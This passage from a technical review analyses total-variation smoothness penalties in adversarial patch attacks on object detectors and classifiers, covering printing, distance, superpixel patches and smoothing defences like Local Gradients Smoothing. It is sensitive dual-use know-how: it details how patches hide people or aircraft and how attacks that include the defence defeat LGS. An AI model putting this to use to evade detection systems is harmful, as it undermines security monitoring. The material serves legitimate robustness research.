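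The absolute form has no such exact formula, but it does set a limit. Each $D_k$ is a sum of the differences multiplied by numbers of size 1, so $|D_k|$ can't exceed the sum of the absolute differences. It follows that, for every $k$ other than 0,

$$|X_k|\le\frac{TV_{abs}}{2\,|\sin(\pi k/N)|}.$$

The limit is tightest for the fastest wave, where the sine is 1. The row 0 7 0 7 0 7 0 7, treated as a loop, has a TV of 56, so the limit on its fastest coefficient is 28, and the coefficient equals that limit.

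A row that is half black and half white also reaches the limit, at every odd-numbered frequency at once. Its coefficients are small because its TV is only 2, but no row with the same TV could have larger ones at those frequencies. Low absolute TV therefore limits the amount of fine detail in a patch, but a sharp edge can still reach that limit. A smooth ramp with the same TV would have much smaller coefficients at the high frequencies, apart from the contribution of the false edge where the loop closes.

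### How the penalty moves one pixel

Consider a pixel whose four neighbours all have the value 0.5, while it has the value $0.5+\delta$, with $\delta$ above zero. The three penalties and their gradients with respect to this pixel are:

| Form | Penalty from this pixel | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | $4\delta$ | 4 |
| Square-root | $3.41\,\delta$ | 3.41 |
| Squared | $4\delta^2$ | $8\delta$ |

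The 3.41 is $2+\sqrt2$. The pixel's own term contributes $\sqrt2$ because it contains two differences under one root, and the terms of the pixels above and to the left contribute 1 each because they contain one difference each.

In the absolute and square-root forms, the penalty pulls a pixel towards its neighbours with the same strength however small the difference, whereas in the squared form the pull weakens as the pixel approaches them. The forms therefore produce different patches when the penalty competes with an attack. Suppose the penalty's weight is 0.1, the neighbours stay fixed, and the attack pushes the pixel to be brighter with a constant gradient of strength $g$.

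With the absolute form, the penalty pulls the pixel towards its neighbours with a strength of 0.4. If $g$ is 0.3, the penalty is stronger and the pixel ends up identical to its neighbours. If $g$ is 0.5, the attack is stronger and the pixel keeps getting brighter until $g$ falls or the pixel reaches white. With the squared form, the two gradients cancel at $\delta=g/0.8$, so a $g$ of 0.3 leaves the pixel 0.375 brighter than its neighbours. The absolute form therefore removes detail that helps the attack a little and leaves detail that helps it a lot mostly intact, while the squared form shrinks both.

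In real optimisation, the neighbours move too, and the attack's gradient changes with every batch of photographs. Adam, the optimiser that Thys and colleagues used, also rescales the steps, but it rescales the combined gradient of the whole loss, so the attack and the penalty still cancel at the same point. The square-root form has no derivative where a pixel exactly matches both its neighbours. Programmers can avoid this problem by adding a tiny constant under the root.

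### Too little weight and too much

If the penalty's weight is too small, the attack's gradient exceeds the penalty's gradient almost everywhere and the noise stays. If the weight is too large, the optimiser can reduce the loss most by making the patch plain, and the detector finds the object again.

Dimitriu and colleagues tested this by varying the smoothness weight on the truck. Their pattern covers the whole painted body, so it is strictly a texture-based attack rather than a patch. They rendered the truck in the game engine Unreal Engine 5 and optimised the pattern against the detector YOLOv8. Their penalty compares each pixel with the others in the 3 by 3 square around it. Below a weight of 0.01, the texture could become very noisy. Above 1, it was too smooth to deceive the detector well, and at 100 it was plain black. They settled on 0.1.

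The black texture is odd, because every plain colour has a TV of zero. The paper's formula for fast computation offers one possible explanation. It expands the sum of squared differences around a pixel of brightness $T$ as

$$D=k^2T^2-2T\,(T*K)+T^2*K,$$

where $*K$ means adding up the surrounding square with the weights in a grid $K$. This is correct if every weight is 1, but the paper sets each to $1/k^2$. With $k=3$, a flat area of brightness $c$ then gives $9c^2-2c^2+c^2=8c^2$ instead of zero. If the code follows the printed formula, the penalty is lowest for black, and a large weight would darken the whole texture. A simpler possibility is that the texture was black from the start. The researchers found that black was the best starting point for most detectors, and a black texture under an overwhelming penalty would have no reason to change.

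They also removed parts of their loss to see what each contributed. The table gives the AP50 in per cent for the target, YOLOv8, and for two detectors not used in the optimisation. A lower figure means a stronger attack. The class term lowers the detector's confidence, and the overlap term reduces the overlap between predicted boxes and the truck's true box.

| Loss | YOLOv8 | Faster R-CNN | DETR |
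|---|---|---|---|
| Original truck, no attack | 72.95 | 83.77 | 64.41 |
| Class | 2.83 | 48.84 | 42.80 |
| Class and smoothness | 3.73 | 49.79 | 46.38 |
| Class and overlap | 1.89 | 37.86 | 31.05 |
| Class, overlap and smoothness | 0.99 | 31.57 | 26.00 |

Adding smoothness to the class term alone made the attack slightly weaker, as one would expect from an extra constraint. Adding it to the class and overlap terms made the attack stronger, especially on the two unseen detectors. This second result is less certain, because the row for class and overlap has identical figures for all six detectors in the paper's AP50 and detection rate tables. No other row does, so one of the two may be a copying error. The differences of about one point on YOLOv8 could also be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that a moderate smoothness weight did little to weaken this attack.

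In an earlier experiment, the penalty reduced attack success more. Singh and colleagues made eyeglass-shaped patches in 2022 that impersonate another person to a face recognition network, using four attack algorithms and 100 images for each combination of methods. The square-root penalty roughly halved the average TV of the attacks, from 39.31 to 19.39. It also lowered the digital success rate on the networks used to make the patches. On unseen networks, the patches without a penalty succeeded about 1.6 times as often as those with one. The truck and eyeglass experiments differ in target, area and weighting, so it is hard to say which difference explains the disagreement.

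### Variants and the faults they correct

Singh and colleagues argued that plain TV reduces the attack's success because it constrains every pixel from the first step, before the attack has found a useful pattern. They instead choose a reference value for each pixel and penalise the difference between two neighbours only if both have moved further than a threshold $\tau$ from their reference values. Hardly any pairs meet this condition at the start, but more do as the pattern grows.

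Plain TV allows a small smooth area with a very different colour from the rest of the patch, but adds a penalty proportional to the length and contrast of the area's border. They also say that plain TV does not allow such an area, which is too strong. The threshold does reduce the penalty, because the jump across a border doesn't count when the pixels on one side are still near their reference values.

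The resulting patches had an average TV of 20.93, nearly as low as with the plain penalty. They succeeded about as often as patches made with no penalty against the networks used to make them, and 2.88 times as often as plain TV patches against unseen networks. Starting the penalty late can therefore make patches about as smooth while reducing their success much less, at least for these face recognition networks from 2022 and earlier.

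Other variants change which neighbours count. In *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector*, Lei, Jiang and colleagues (2022) compared each pixel with all eight neighbours, objecting that the usual formula uses only those below and to the right. But summing that formula over the whole image already covers every horizontal and vertical pair, so only the diagonal pairs are new. These reverse whether a checkerboard or stripes are penalised more. In the usual square-root form, a pixel inside a one-pixel checkerboard contributes 1.41 and a pixel inside one-pixel stripes contributes 1. With eight neighbours, the checkerboard pixel contributes 2 and the striped pixel 2.45, because diagonal neighbours match in a checkerboard but differ in stripes.

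Lei and colleagues' patches hid people from YOLOv3 93.68% of the time, compared with 91.12% for the method of Thys and colleagues. However, Lei and colleagues also added a module that reweights the patch's frequencies, and they did not test the new TV formula separately, so the gain may have nothing to do with the formula.

*TACO* extends the same idea with a square neighbourhood. At its default setting of $k=3$, the penalty is the eight-neighbour formula divided by the number of pixels. A larger $k$ would change the penalty more, because it also compares pixels that are further apart. In the squared form, the 32-pixel wave has a weight of 0.152 when the compared pixels are two apart, and 0.038 when they are adjacent. An attacker could use a larger $k$ to suppress coarse patterns as well as grain, though this would probably weaken the attack more.

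Lian and colleagues divided their background pattern into a grid of tiles, 16 in their example, and optimised alternate tiles against different detectors. Squared TV left a visible grid where the tiles met, so they multiplied the differences near each boundary by a larger weight. This weight is $\delta$ at the boundary and falls to 1 at a distance of $\delta$ pixels.

This still left patterns that looked smooth in only one direction, so they added each difference a second time with its sign reversed. As written, this exactly doubles the penalty without making it more even, because $(a-b)^2$ equals $(b-a)^2$. The pattern they show for the new formula is smoother, possibly because of the doubled weight or because their code differs from the formula.

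A recent variant addresses the opposite fault, a patch that becomes too plain to work. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, add this appearance term to their attack loss:

$$L_{app}=(\mu_p-0.5)^2+\max(0,\sigma_{min}-\sigma_p)+\lambda_{smooth}\|\nabla p\|_2^2$$

Here $\mu_p$ is the average pixel value of the patch, and $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread around that average. The first part keeps the patch near medium brightness. The middle part adds a penalty when $\sigma_p$ falls below a minimum, $\sigma_{min}$. The paper's term for this minimum is "minimum variance", although the formula uses the standard deviation. The last part is squared TV, where $\nabla p$ stands for the differences between neighbouring pixels.

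A plain grey patch would score perfectly on the first and last parts, but the middle part penalises it. Because the spread of pixel values does not depend on where the pixels are, the middle part can be satisfied without fine detail. On the 4 by 4 grid, the checkerboard and the half-and-half image both have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the ramp has 0.37. With a minimum of 0.3, all three would avoid the penalty, and the ramp would then score best because it has the lowest squared TV. The combined term therefore pushes the patch towards broad, soft shading with clear differences between light and dark areas.

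It is unclear how much the appearance term helps. Yan and colleagues' full method reduced YOLOv5's average precision on the Inria photographs to 6.19%, compared with 13.39% for the patch of Thys and colleagues. But the method also attacks the detector's boxes and the step that removes duplicate boxes, and the main ablations varied only those attack losses, not the appearance term.

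## Do smoother patches survive printing, cameras and distance better?

A patch with large features keeps more of its pattern at a distance than one with pixel-level detail, because a distant camera averages neighbouring patch pixels. Digital tests on small figures support this. It is much less certain that a TV penalty makes a printed patch more effective. Many attackers say it does, but few have tested printed patches made with different amounts of smoothing.

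### From the file to the detector

Printing can preserve fine detail if the patch is large enough. In *DOEPatch* (2023), the attackers printed a 300 by 300 pixel patch at 30 by 30 cm on a white cotton T-shirt, so each patch pixel was a millimetre wide. A printer with 300 dots per inch prints about 12 dots per millimetre, which should be enough to reproduce a one-pixel checkerboard at that size. If the same patch were printed 3 cm wide, each pixel would get roughly one dot, and neighbouring pixels would blur together.

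Colour is a bigger problem in print, because inks can't reproduce every colour that a screen can. For face recognition patches, *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) used photo paper instead of ordinary paper to keep the colours close to the digital version. On cloth, ink can spread, and creases distort the pattern.

*DOEPatch* also reports that its patch had a lower TV after printing than before. The paper attributes this to the printer not reproducing some of the colours accurately. TV also falls when contrast falls, so the lower value doesn't prove that printing removes fine detail.

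The camera then removes detail in several steps. The lens spreads each point of light over a small spot, which grows if the patch is out of focus. Each sensor pixel averages the light that falls on it and adds some random noise. Most colour sensors record only red, green or blue at each pixel, and the camera estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, so it loses fine colour patterns sooner than fine patterns of light and dark. JPEG or video compression may discard more detail.

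Finally, software resizes the frame for the detector. Na, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, filmed printed patches on the shelves of a mock shop. Their webcam can record frames 2,592 pixels wide, and they trained their detector on images 1,088 pixels wide. Resizing a frame from the first width to the second would shrink everything in it by a factor of 2.4.

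Distance often matters more than any of these stages. Suppose a detector takes images 416 pixels wide from a camera with a 60-degree field of view. A 40 cm patch is 72 pixels wide at 2 metres, 29 at 5 metres and 16 at 9 metres.

Attackers simulate some of these effects during optimisation. Thys and colleagues note that a camera may blur the patch, but their random transformations did not include blur.

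### The non-printability score constrains colour

The non-printability score addresses the colour problem. Thys and colleagues define it as

$$L_{nps}=\sum_{p_{patch}\in P}\;\min_{c_{print}\in C}\,|p_{patch}-c_{print}|,$$

where $P$ is the patch, $p_{patch}$ is one of its pixels and $C$ is a set of colours that the printer can produce. The formula adds up each pixel's distance from the nearest printable colour but never compares a pixel with its neighbours, so shuffling all the pixels in a patch would leave the score unchanged.

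The score can even favour a noisy pattern over a smooth one. Suppose a printer can produce only black (0), mid-grey (0.5) and white (1). On the 4 by 4 grid from the previous section, three of the patterns then have these scores:

| Image | Absolute TV | Non-printability score |
|---|---|---|
| One-pixel checkerboard | 24 | 0 |
| Left half black, right half white | 4 | 0 |
| Ramp from black to white | 4 | 1.33 |

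The ramp has eight pixels with values of 1/3 or 2/3, each 1/6 away from mid-grey. The checkerboard has only printable colours, so its score is perfect. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) describes the score as a measure of how faithfully a printer can reproduce the patch's colours, and lists TV separately.

### A 300-pixel patch filmed at 30 pixels

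If a patch 300 pixels wide appears only 30 pixels wide in the camera's image, each camera pixel records the average of a 10 by 10 block of patch pixels. The table shows how this averaging affects black and white checkerboards with squares of different sizes. In the last column, the patch has shifted by half a camera pixel, or five patch pixels, both horizontally and vertically.

| Size of squares (patch pixels) | Lined up with the camera pixels | Shifted by half a camera pixel |
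|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uniform grey | Uniform grey |
| 10 | Full contrast | Uniform grey |
| 20 | Full contrast | 25% of camera pixels at full contrast, the rest grey |
| 40 | Full contrast | 56% of camera pixels at full contrast, the rest grey |

In the one-pixel checkerboard, every camera pixel covers 50 black and 50 white squares, so the pattern disappears wherever the patch is. With 10-pixel squares, the result depends on how the squares line up with the camera pixels. If they line up exactly, each camera pixel covers a single square. If they are offset by half a square in both directions, each camera pixel covers a quarter of two black and two white squares, and the pattern disappears. Averaged over all possible shifts, a quarter of the contrast remains. Squares at least 20 pixels wide always contain one whole camera pixel, so some of their contrast survives at any alignment.

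A TV penalty discourages the detail that distance removes, but it doesn't penalise all of that detail equally. When each camera pixel spans 10 patch pixels, the image can't represent a wave with a cycle shorter than two camera pixels, or 20 patch pixels. The camera therefore removes both the finest wave and one with a cycle of 8 patch pixels, but squared TV penalises the 8-pixel wave much less.

Smoothing a patch helps at a distance only if it leads the optimiser to find useful coarse patterns, because the camera would lose the fine detail anyway. Random rescaling during optimisation already encourages such patterns, because fine detail has less effect on the detector's score when the patch is shrunk. A TV penalty may therefore add little to an attack that simulates distance well.

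Simulated shrinking doesn't always match a camera, though. Simple bilinear interpolation mixes only the four patch pixels nearest to each sampling point, so a tenfold reduction in width and height ignores at least 96 of every 100 pixels. If a one-pixel checkerboard is shrunk this way and the sampling points fall exactly on pixels, every point lands on the same colour, because the points are ten pixels apart. The result is solid black or white, where a camera would record grey. A patch optimised with this kind of shrinking could depend on single pixels that a distant camera wouldn't resolve.

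A TV penalty would discourage that dependence. *TPatch* (2024) and *SwitchPatch* (2025) add a TV term to stop their patches from overfitting to digital images, and the dependence may be part of that overfitting.

### Moving the attack to lower frequencies

In 2022, Lei and colleagues tried to make patches work better on people who appear small in the image. They convert the patch to one brightness channel and two colour channels, apply a Fourier transform, multiply each frequency by a learned weight, and transform the result back. The optimiser adjusts these weights together with the pixels. This is meant to make the attack depend more on low frequencies, which shrinking affects least. The printed formula applies the weights before the Fourier transform, which would make the transform and its inverse cancel out, but the text and diagram apply them to the frequencies.

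They optimised patches of 950 by 950 pixels on 12,000 photographs and tested them on 4,000 others, using images 612 pixels wide. A person counted as small if their height was less than 30% of the image's, and as large if it was more than 60%. A small person was therefore less than 184 pixels tall, so the patch had to shrink by a factor of more than five to fit. The table gives the share of people whom the detector YOLOv3 missed:

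| Patch | Large (%) | Medium (%) | Small (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.26 | 13.61 | 20.69 |
| Random noise | 23.62 | 16.60 | 25.01 |
| Method of Thys and colleagues | 96.98 | 92.52 | 83.03 |
| With frequency weights | 96.75 | 96.41 | 87.21 |

The frequency weights made almost no difference for large people but raised success by about four percentage points for medium and small ones, as would be expected if the older patch was losing useful detail as it shrank. On two other detectors, success also changed little for large people but rose for small ones, from 72.99% to 75.55% on RetinaNet and from 53.34% to 57.12% on YOLOv4. The eight-neighbour TV formula could also account for some of the gain.

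For the patches in the table, the researchers applied the frequency weights only during the first seven rounds of training. Keeping the weights throughout weakened the attack, which the paper attributes to suppressing too much frequency information. The size of this effect is uncertain because the four success rates for that version are within 0.01 points of those from a test of the best patch saved as a JPEG, so one set may be a copying error. This possible error also casts doubt on the paper's claim that the new patches resist JPEG compression better.

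These tests support the idea that lower-frequency patches survive shrinking better, but they were all done digitally, without a printer or camera.

### Superpixels inside the training loop

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, published by Harrison Bagley and colleagues in November 2025, takes a more direct approach to the same problem. It divides the patch into superpixels, which are small regions of uniform colour. A clustering algorithm called SLIC assigns each pixel to the cluster with the smallest distance

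$$D=\sqrt{\omega D_s^2+D_c^2},$$

where $D_s$ is the distance in the image from the pixel to the centre of the cluster, $D_c$ is the difference between the pixel's colour and the cluster's average colour, and $\omega$ sets how much position counts. Every pixel then takes the average colour of its cluster.

Earlier attackers ran SLIC once, before optimisation. Bagley and colleagues run it at every step, so the regions can change shape as the patch develops. This requires a gradient through the clustering, which is difficult because each pixel belongs entirely to one cluster. They therefore treat the assignments as fixed when computing the gradient. In their derivation, every pixel receives the average gradient of its cluster, so pixels in the same cluster no longer receive separate updates.

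The rest of the method follows Thys and colleagues. It uses the same detector (YOLOv2), the Inria photographs and the square-root form of TV, here with a weight of 2.5. The researchers left out the non-printability score because they planned to show their patches on a screen.

The researchers made patches with between 500 and 4,000 superpixels. The attack was ineffective below about 1,000 superpixels, improved sharply at that point and then levelled off. Changing the TV weight from 2.5 to zero made a negligible difference to the average objectness score. This comparison is weak evidence about ordinary patches, because the superpixels had already removed most of the fine detail that TV would penalise.

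The table gives YOLOv2's average precision (AP) on the Inria test photographs. A lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Patch | AP (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Random noise | 92.23 |
| AdvPatch | 24.97 |
| AdvPatch without the non-printability score | 44.60 |
| Patch clustered only after training | 30.64 |
| SPAP-1 (4,000 superpixels) | 22.23 |
| SPAP-2 (3,600 superpixels) | 16.28 |

AdvPatch was surprisingly weaker without the non-printability score, since removing a constraint normally gives an attacker more freedom. AdvPatch may have been the original patch from 2019, while the researchers trained the other version themselves. The difference would then reflect separate training runs as well as the missing term. The version without the score would also be the fairer comparison for the superpixel patches, and their advantage would be much larger than it appears against AdvPatch.

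The superpixel patches also transferred somewhat better. SPAP-1 produced an AP 2 to 12 points lower than AdvPatch did on six of seven detectors that the researchers had not used for training.

For the physical tests, Bagley and colleagues displayed the patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities, in a laboratory with controlled lighting. The screen let them swap patches without changing the position, pose or light. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres away, and from up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees above or below. For each patch, they took the detector's highest score in every frame and averaged it over the frames. They used a black screen and a patch of random noise as controls.

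SPAP-1 and SPAP-2 lowered the score more than AdvPatch did at most distances and angles. All the trained patches tended to lose their effect as the camera moved away, though with large, unexplained spikes. In a looser test with real people, SPAP-1 and AdvPatch both worked only some of the time and usually failed when the person turned or moved. The researchers did not report physical results against detectors not used in training because those results were too weak.

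These tests show that a superpixel patch can keep its advantage in front of a camera, but not that it withstands distance better. SPAP-1 and SPAP-2 were already stronger than AdvPatch digitally, so one would expect them to lead at most distances anyway. A lead that grew with distance would be better evidence, but the paper does not claim one. The tests also don't isolate the effect of TV, because SPAP-1 and SPAP-2 had the same TV weight. The patches were shown on a screen, so the tests don't cover the effects of ink, paper or cloth.

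### Soft gradients or hard edges?

Bagley and colleagues argue that superpixels improve on TV because TV produces only smooth colour gradients, whereas superpixels produce flat regions with hard edges. Their description of TV is fair for the squared form but too strong for the square-root form they use, which allows flat regions with hard edges but does not require them.

Superpixels do require them, and also limit the number of separate colours, whatever the attack's gradient. A low-resolution patch has a similar limit. Na and colleagues optimised patches of 64 by 64 pixels, which have 4,096 coloured squares, about as many as SPAP-1 has superpixels. Unlike these squares, superpixels can change shape to fit the pattern.

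Hard edges probably matter little at a distance. In the earlier example, a sharp edge through the middle of a camera pixel gives one grey pixel between black and white, and so does a ramp that spans exactly that pixel. The size of the regions matters more. If a patch of 300 by 300 pixels had 4,000 superpixels, they would average about five pixels across, so each camera pixel in the example would still blend four or five of them.

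### Has anyone measured the benefit in print?

In *CBA*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) come closest to a direct test of the TV penalty on printed patches. Their patches surround an aircraft and hide it from detectors in aerial images. They used the detector SSD to make patches with TV weights of 0, 0.15, 1.5, 15 and 150, printed them on a colour laser printer, and tested them on 18 model aircraft at 1:400 scale.

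They conclude that a patch may lose much of its attack strength between the digital file and the camera image if the weight is too small, while too large a weight makes the pattern too simple to work well. They chose a weight of 1.5. With that patch, SSD detected none of the 18 aircraft with a confidence of at least 0.2. Without a patch, its average confidence was 0.996.

This experiment supports moderate smoothing, but the evidence is limited. It covers one detector, and the researchers did not report how the same five patches performed digitally, so the smoother patch might have been a better attack even before printing. The small scale could also exaggerate the benefit of smoothing. A 40-metre aircraft becomes a 10 cm model, so the patch's pixels are probably much smaller than on a T-shirt, and the printer is more likely to blur them.

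Other papers offer less evidence. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) removed the smoothness term from a camouflage attack and concluded that smooth, continuous textures better resist interference from the environment. However, the camouflage is closer to a painted surface than to a patch. *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* tried a TV term to smooth its face patches for physical use and found that the term worked less well than a scaling step.

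Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023) justify the TV penalty in *DAP* by arguing that sampling noise may stop cameras from accurately capturing extreme differences between adjacent pixels. Without the penalty, they saw sharper colour changes in the patch, but they gave no attack score. They also filmed printed T-shirts from about three metres, but both patches they compared used a TV penalty.

Na and colleagues likewise say that both TV and the non-printability score help a patch keep working after it is printed and filmed. Their digital patches hid between 91% and 95% of objects from YOLOv5. The printed ones succeeded in 69.1% of frames for snacks and 77.6% for fruit. The two tests used different sets of objects, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much printing and filming weakened the patches. The experiment confirms that smoothed patches can work in print, but it can't show whether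 smoothing helped because the TV weight stayed the same throughout.

The benefit of TV for printed patches is therefore plausible but mostly assumed. Its drawbacks are better documented, at least in digital tests. In Singh and colleagues' eyeglass experiments, the penalty lowered attack success on both familiar and unseen networks. The timing of the smoothing also seems to matter. Bagley and colleagues got an AP of 30.64% when they clustered a patch after training, compared with 22.23% and 16.28% when they clustered it during training. If smoothing is applied from the start, the optimiser can find a pattern that doesn't need the detail that smoothing removes.

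## Can a defence remove a patch by smoothing the image?

Smoothing an image can undo many existing patches, but it usually fails once the attacker optimises the patch with the smoothing in place. The simplest defences filter every pixel. Others look for noisy blocks and change only those, or filter the signals inside the network. A defence that changes only the image works with any model, so *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) also considers such defences for detectors, but most tests used image classifiers.

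### Filtering every pixel

A JPEG encoder converts the picture to one brightness channel and two colour channels, shrinks the colour channels, and applies the cosine transform to each block of 8 by 8 pixels. It then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number, so any coefficient smaller than half a step becomes zero. The steps are generally larger for fine detail, which people notice less, and they grow as the quality setting falls.

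This rounding removes faint noise much more often than strong noise. For the finest of the 64 cosine patterns in a grey block with pixel values from 0 to 255, the standard step at quality 80 is 40, so the coefficient survives only if its size is above 20. If an attacker shifts every pixel of a plain block up or down by 8 at random, the coefficient has a typical size of 8 and survives about 1% of the time. In a block from a patch with completely random pixel values, the typical size is 74, and the coefficient survives 79% of the time. Even at quality 30, where the step is 164, it survives 27% of the time.

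TV minimisation, the denoising method of Rudin, Osher and Fatemi, has a similar weakness. The defender replaces an image $x$ with the image $u$ that solves

$$\min_u\;\tfrac12\sum(u-x)^2+\mu\,TV_{abs}(u)$$

Suppose a square $k$ pixels wide differs from a plain background by $\delta$. If the square keeps its shape and the background stays fixed, the solution reduces the difference to $\delta-4\mu/k$, or to zero if that is negative. Unless it disappears, a square of a given width therefore loses the same amount of contrast however strong it was. With $\mu=0.01$, a single pixel loses up to 0.04. A pixel that differs by 8/255, or 0.031, disappears, while one that differs by 0.5 keeps 0.46. A ten-pixel-wide square that differs by 0.5 keeps 0.496.

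A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value in a small window around it. A 3 by 3 window removes a single odd pixel or a one-pixel line, however strong. A stripe two pixels wide stays, because it fills six of the nine positions. A one-pixel checkerboard also stays, because five of the nine pixels share the centre's colour. A Gaussian filter takes a weighted average instead, which turns the checkerboard almost grey but also blurs the outlines of real objects. Neither filter changes the inside of a larger colour block much.

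Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, compared these filters on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with the Inception v3 classifier. They used the attack from *LaVAN* (2018) to optimise a separate patch for each image, at a random place near the border, without taking the filters into account. The images were 299 pixels wide, so the smallest patches covered about 2% of the area and the largest about 4%. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

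| Filter | No patch | 42-pixel patch | 60-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.61 | 11.00 | 0.78 |
| Median, window of 3 | 70.59 | 63.90 | 59.81 |
| Gaussian, window of 5 | 61.75 | 59.52 | 55.29 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 74.35 | 18.14 | 2.06 |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 70.04 | 45.00 | 22.04 |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 60.25 | 53.10 | 43.59 |
| TV minimisation, weight 10 | 70.21 | 14.48 | 1.73 |
| Three bits per colour value | 72.83 | 13.40 | 1.25 |

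TV minimisation and mild JPEG compression barely helped, as expected from the arithmetic. Reducing each colour value to three bits, or eight levels, also failed, probably because rounding hardly changes a patch that already uses extreme colours.

The median and Gaussian filters worked much better than one would expect if the patches relied mainly on large blocks of colour. But these patches were unusually fragile. Naseer and colleagues note that a LaVAN patch loses its effect if it moves even slightly, so it probably depends on exact pixel-level detail that a small filter can disturb. The filters also lowered accuracy on images without a patch, by five points for the median filter and almost 14 for the Gaussian filter.

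### How Local Gradients Smoothing works

Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS), the defence that Naseer and colleagues proposed, changes only the parts of an image with unusually strong pixel differences. It has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient magnitude at each pixel, $\|\nabla x\|=\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, where $a$ and $b$ are the vertical and horizontal differences between neighbouring pixels.
2. Rescale the magnitudes so that the smallest in the image becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. Call the result $g$.
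3. Divide $g$ into blocks of 15 by 15 pixels that overlap by 5 pixels.
4. Set $g$ to zero in every block whose average is 0.1 or less, then put the blocks back together. Call this map $\bar g$.
5. Multiply each pixel by a factor that falls as $\bar g$ rises:

$$T(x)=x\odot(1-\lambda\,\bar g)$$

The smoothing factor $\lambda$ is usually 2.3, and the method caps $\lambda\bar g$ at 1 so that no pixel becomes negative.

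The gradient here is the change in the image from pixel to pixel, not the gradient of the loss that the attacker uses to optimise the patch. Square-root TV is the sum of the magnitudes of these image gradients, so an attacker who adds that penalty lowers the quantity that LGS searches for.

The last step is loosely called "smoothing", but it darkens pixels instead of averaging them. With $\lambda=2.3$, a selected pixel turns black if its rescaled gradient is above 0.43, and keeps 54% of its brightness if the gradient is 0.2. A patch with strong differences between neighbouring pixels everywhere therefore becomes mostly black, which removes most of its pattern.

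On the same LaVAN patches, LGS worked much better than any whole-image filter. With LGS, accuracy was 71.05% without a patch, 70.90% with the smallest patches and 69.37% with the largest. Lowering $\lambda$ to 1.5 raised accuracy without a patch to 72.72% but lowered accuracy with the largest patches to 55.67%.

Naseer and colleagues also tested Brown and colleagues' toaster sticker, which covered about 10% of the image. They chose 1,000 images that Inception v3 labelled "toaster" with at least 90% confidence, so accuracy without a defence was zero. In another test, they gave the attacker some knowledge of each defence and used 42-pixel patches on 1,000 images. The attack was the straight-through method, referred to here by its more general name, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Of the two results for each defence, accuracy should be high and attack success rate low.

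| Defence | Accuracy with the toaster sticker (%) | Success of the BPDA attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88 |
| LGS | 90.5 | 18 |
| Median filter | 49.1 | 75 |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 45 | 73.3 |
| TV minimisation | 1 | 78.1 |
| Three bits per colour value | 0 | 83 |

The median filter recovered less accuracy against Brown and colleagues' sticker than against the LaVAN patches. They had optimised the sticker over random positions and sizes, which may have made it less dependent on single pixels, but it was also larger, which could also explain the difference.

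Naseer and colleagues concluded that LGS resisted BPDA far better than the other defences did. They argue that LGS leaves little gradient activity in the patch, and that a small patch gives the attacker few pixels to change.

### Attacks that include the smoothing step

BPDA is a poor test of LGS because the straight-through method assumes that a defence returns roughly the image it received, while LGS turns much of a noisy patch black. The attacker's gradients are then wrong inside the patch, so a low success rate may only mean that the attack was poorly optimised.

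A better attack uses the true derivative of LGS. Steps 3 and 4 have no useful gradient because they involve a threshold, but once the blocks are fixed the rest is ordinary arithmetic. For a selected pixel $i$ below the cap, and with the largest and smallest gradients in the image held fixed,

$$\frac{\partial T_i}{\partial x_j}=(1-\lambda g_i)\,[i=j]-\lambda x_i\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial x_j},$$

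where $[i=j]$ is 1 for the pixel itself and 0 for any other. The last term shows how changing a pixel or its neighbour alters the darkening. If the attack needs pixel $i$ to be bright, this term tells the optimiser to reduce the differences around it. The straight-through method leaves the term out.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, ran this attack on Inception v3. They computed gradients through the smoothing step and found that these gave the attack enough information despite the threshold. The attacker could place patches only in the corners of the image. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet in per cent.

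| Patch width (pixels) | Attack ignores LGS | Attack includes LGS |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 78 | 14 |
| 52 | 75 | 5 |
| 60 | 71 | 3 |

The first column largely reproduces the original results, so a faulty copy of LGS is unlikely to explain the collapse.

Yu, Chen and colleagues, in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, found the same with patches that work across many images, also including LGS in both the forward and backward passes of the attack. With LGS, the classifier ResNet-50 was right on 1.0% of images with the Brown patch and 0.6% with a LaVAN patch, compared with 0.3% for both without a defence. MobileNet-V2 was right on 10.5% and 11.5%, up from just under 5%. Against the same kind of attack, their own defence, which limits the size of internal feature vectors, kept ResNet-50 at about 59%. LGS assumes that a patch has stronger pixel variation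 than the rest of the image, and they point out that a patch can work without this.

Cheng and Wang reported the opposite result in *Enhanced Local Gradient Smoothing* (2022). When they put LGS inside the LaVAN loss, the optimiser set the patch to zero, so they could not produce an effective one. They concluded that LGS and their two variants stay robust when the attacker knows about the defence.

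The earlier results are more convincing because Chiang et al. and Yu et al. produced patches that worked, whereas a failed optimisation shows only that one attack did not. The cap on $\lambda\bar g$ may explain the failure. Where the cap applies, the output is black whatever the pixel's value, so the gradient is zero. An attack that starts from random noise could begin with many such pixels.

Another result from Cheng and Wang may offer a way around the problem. When they started a patch from a picture of a baseball instead of random noise, it ended up with much less high-frequency content and reached a lower loss. They did not combine this starting image with the attack on LGS.

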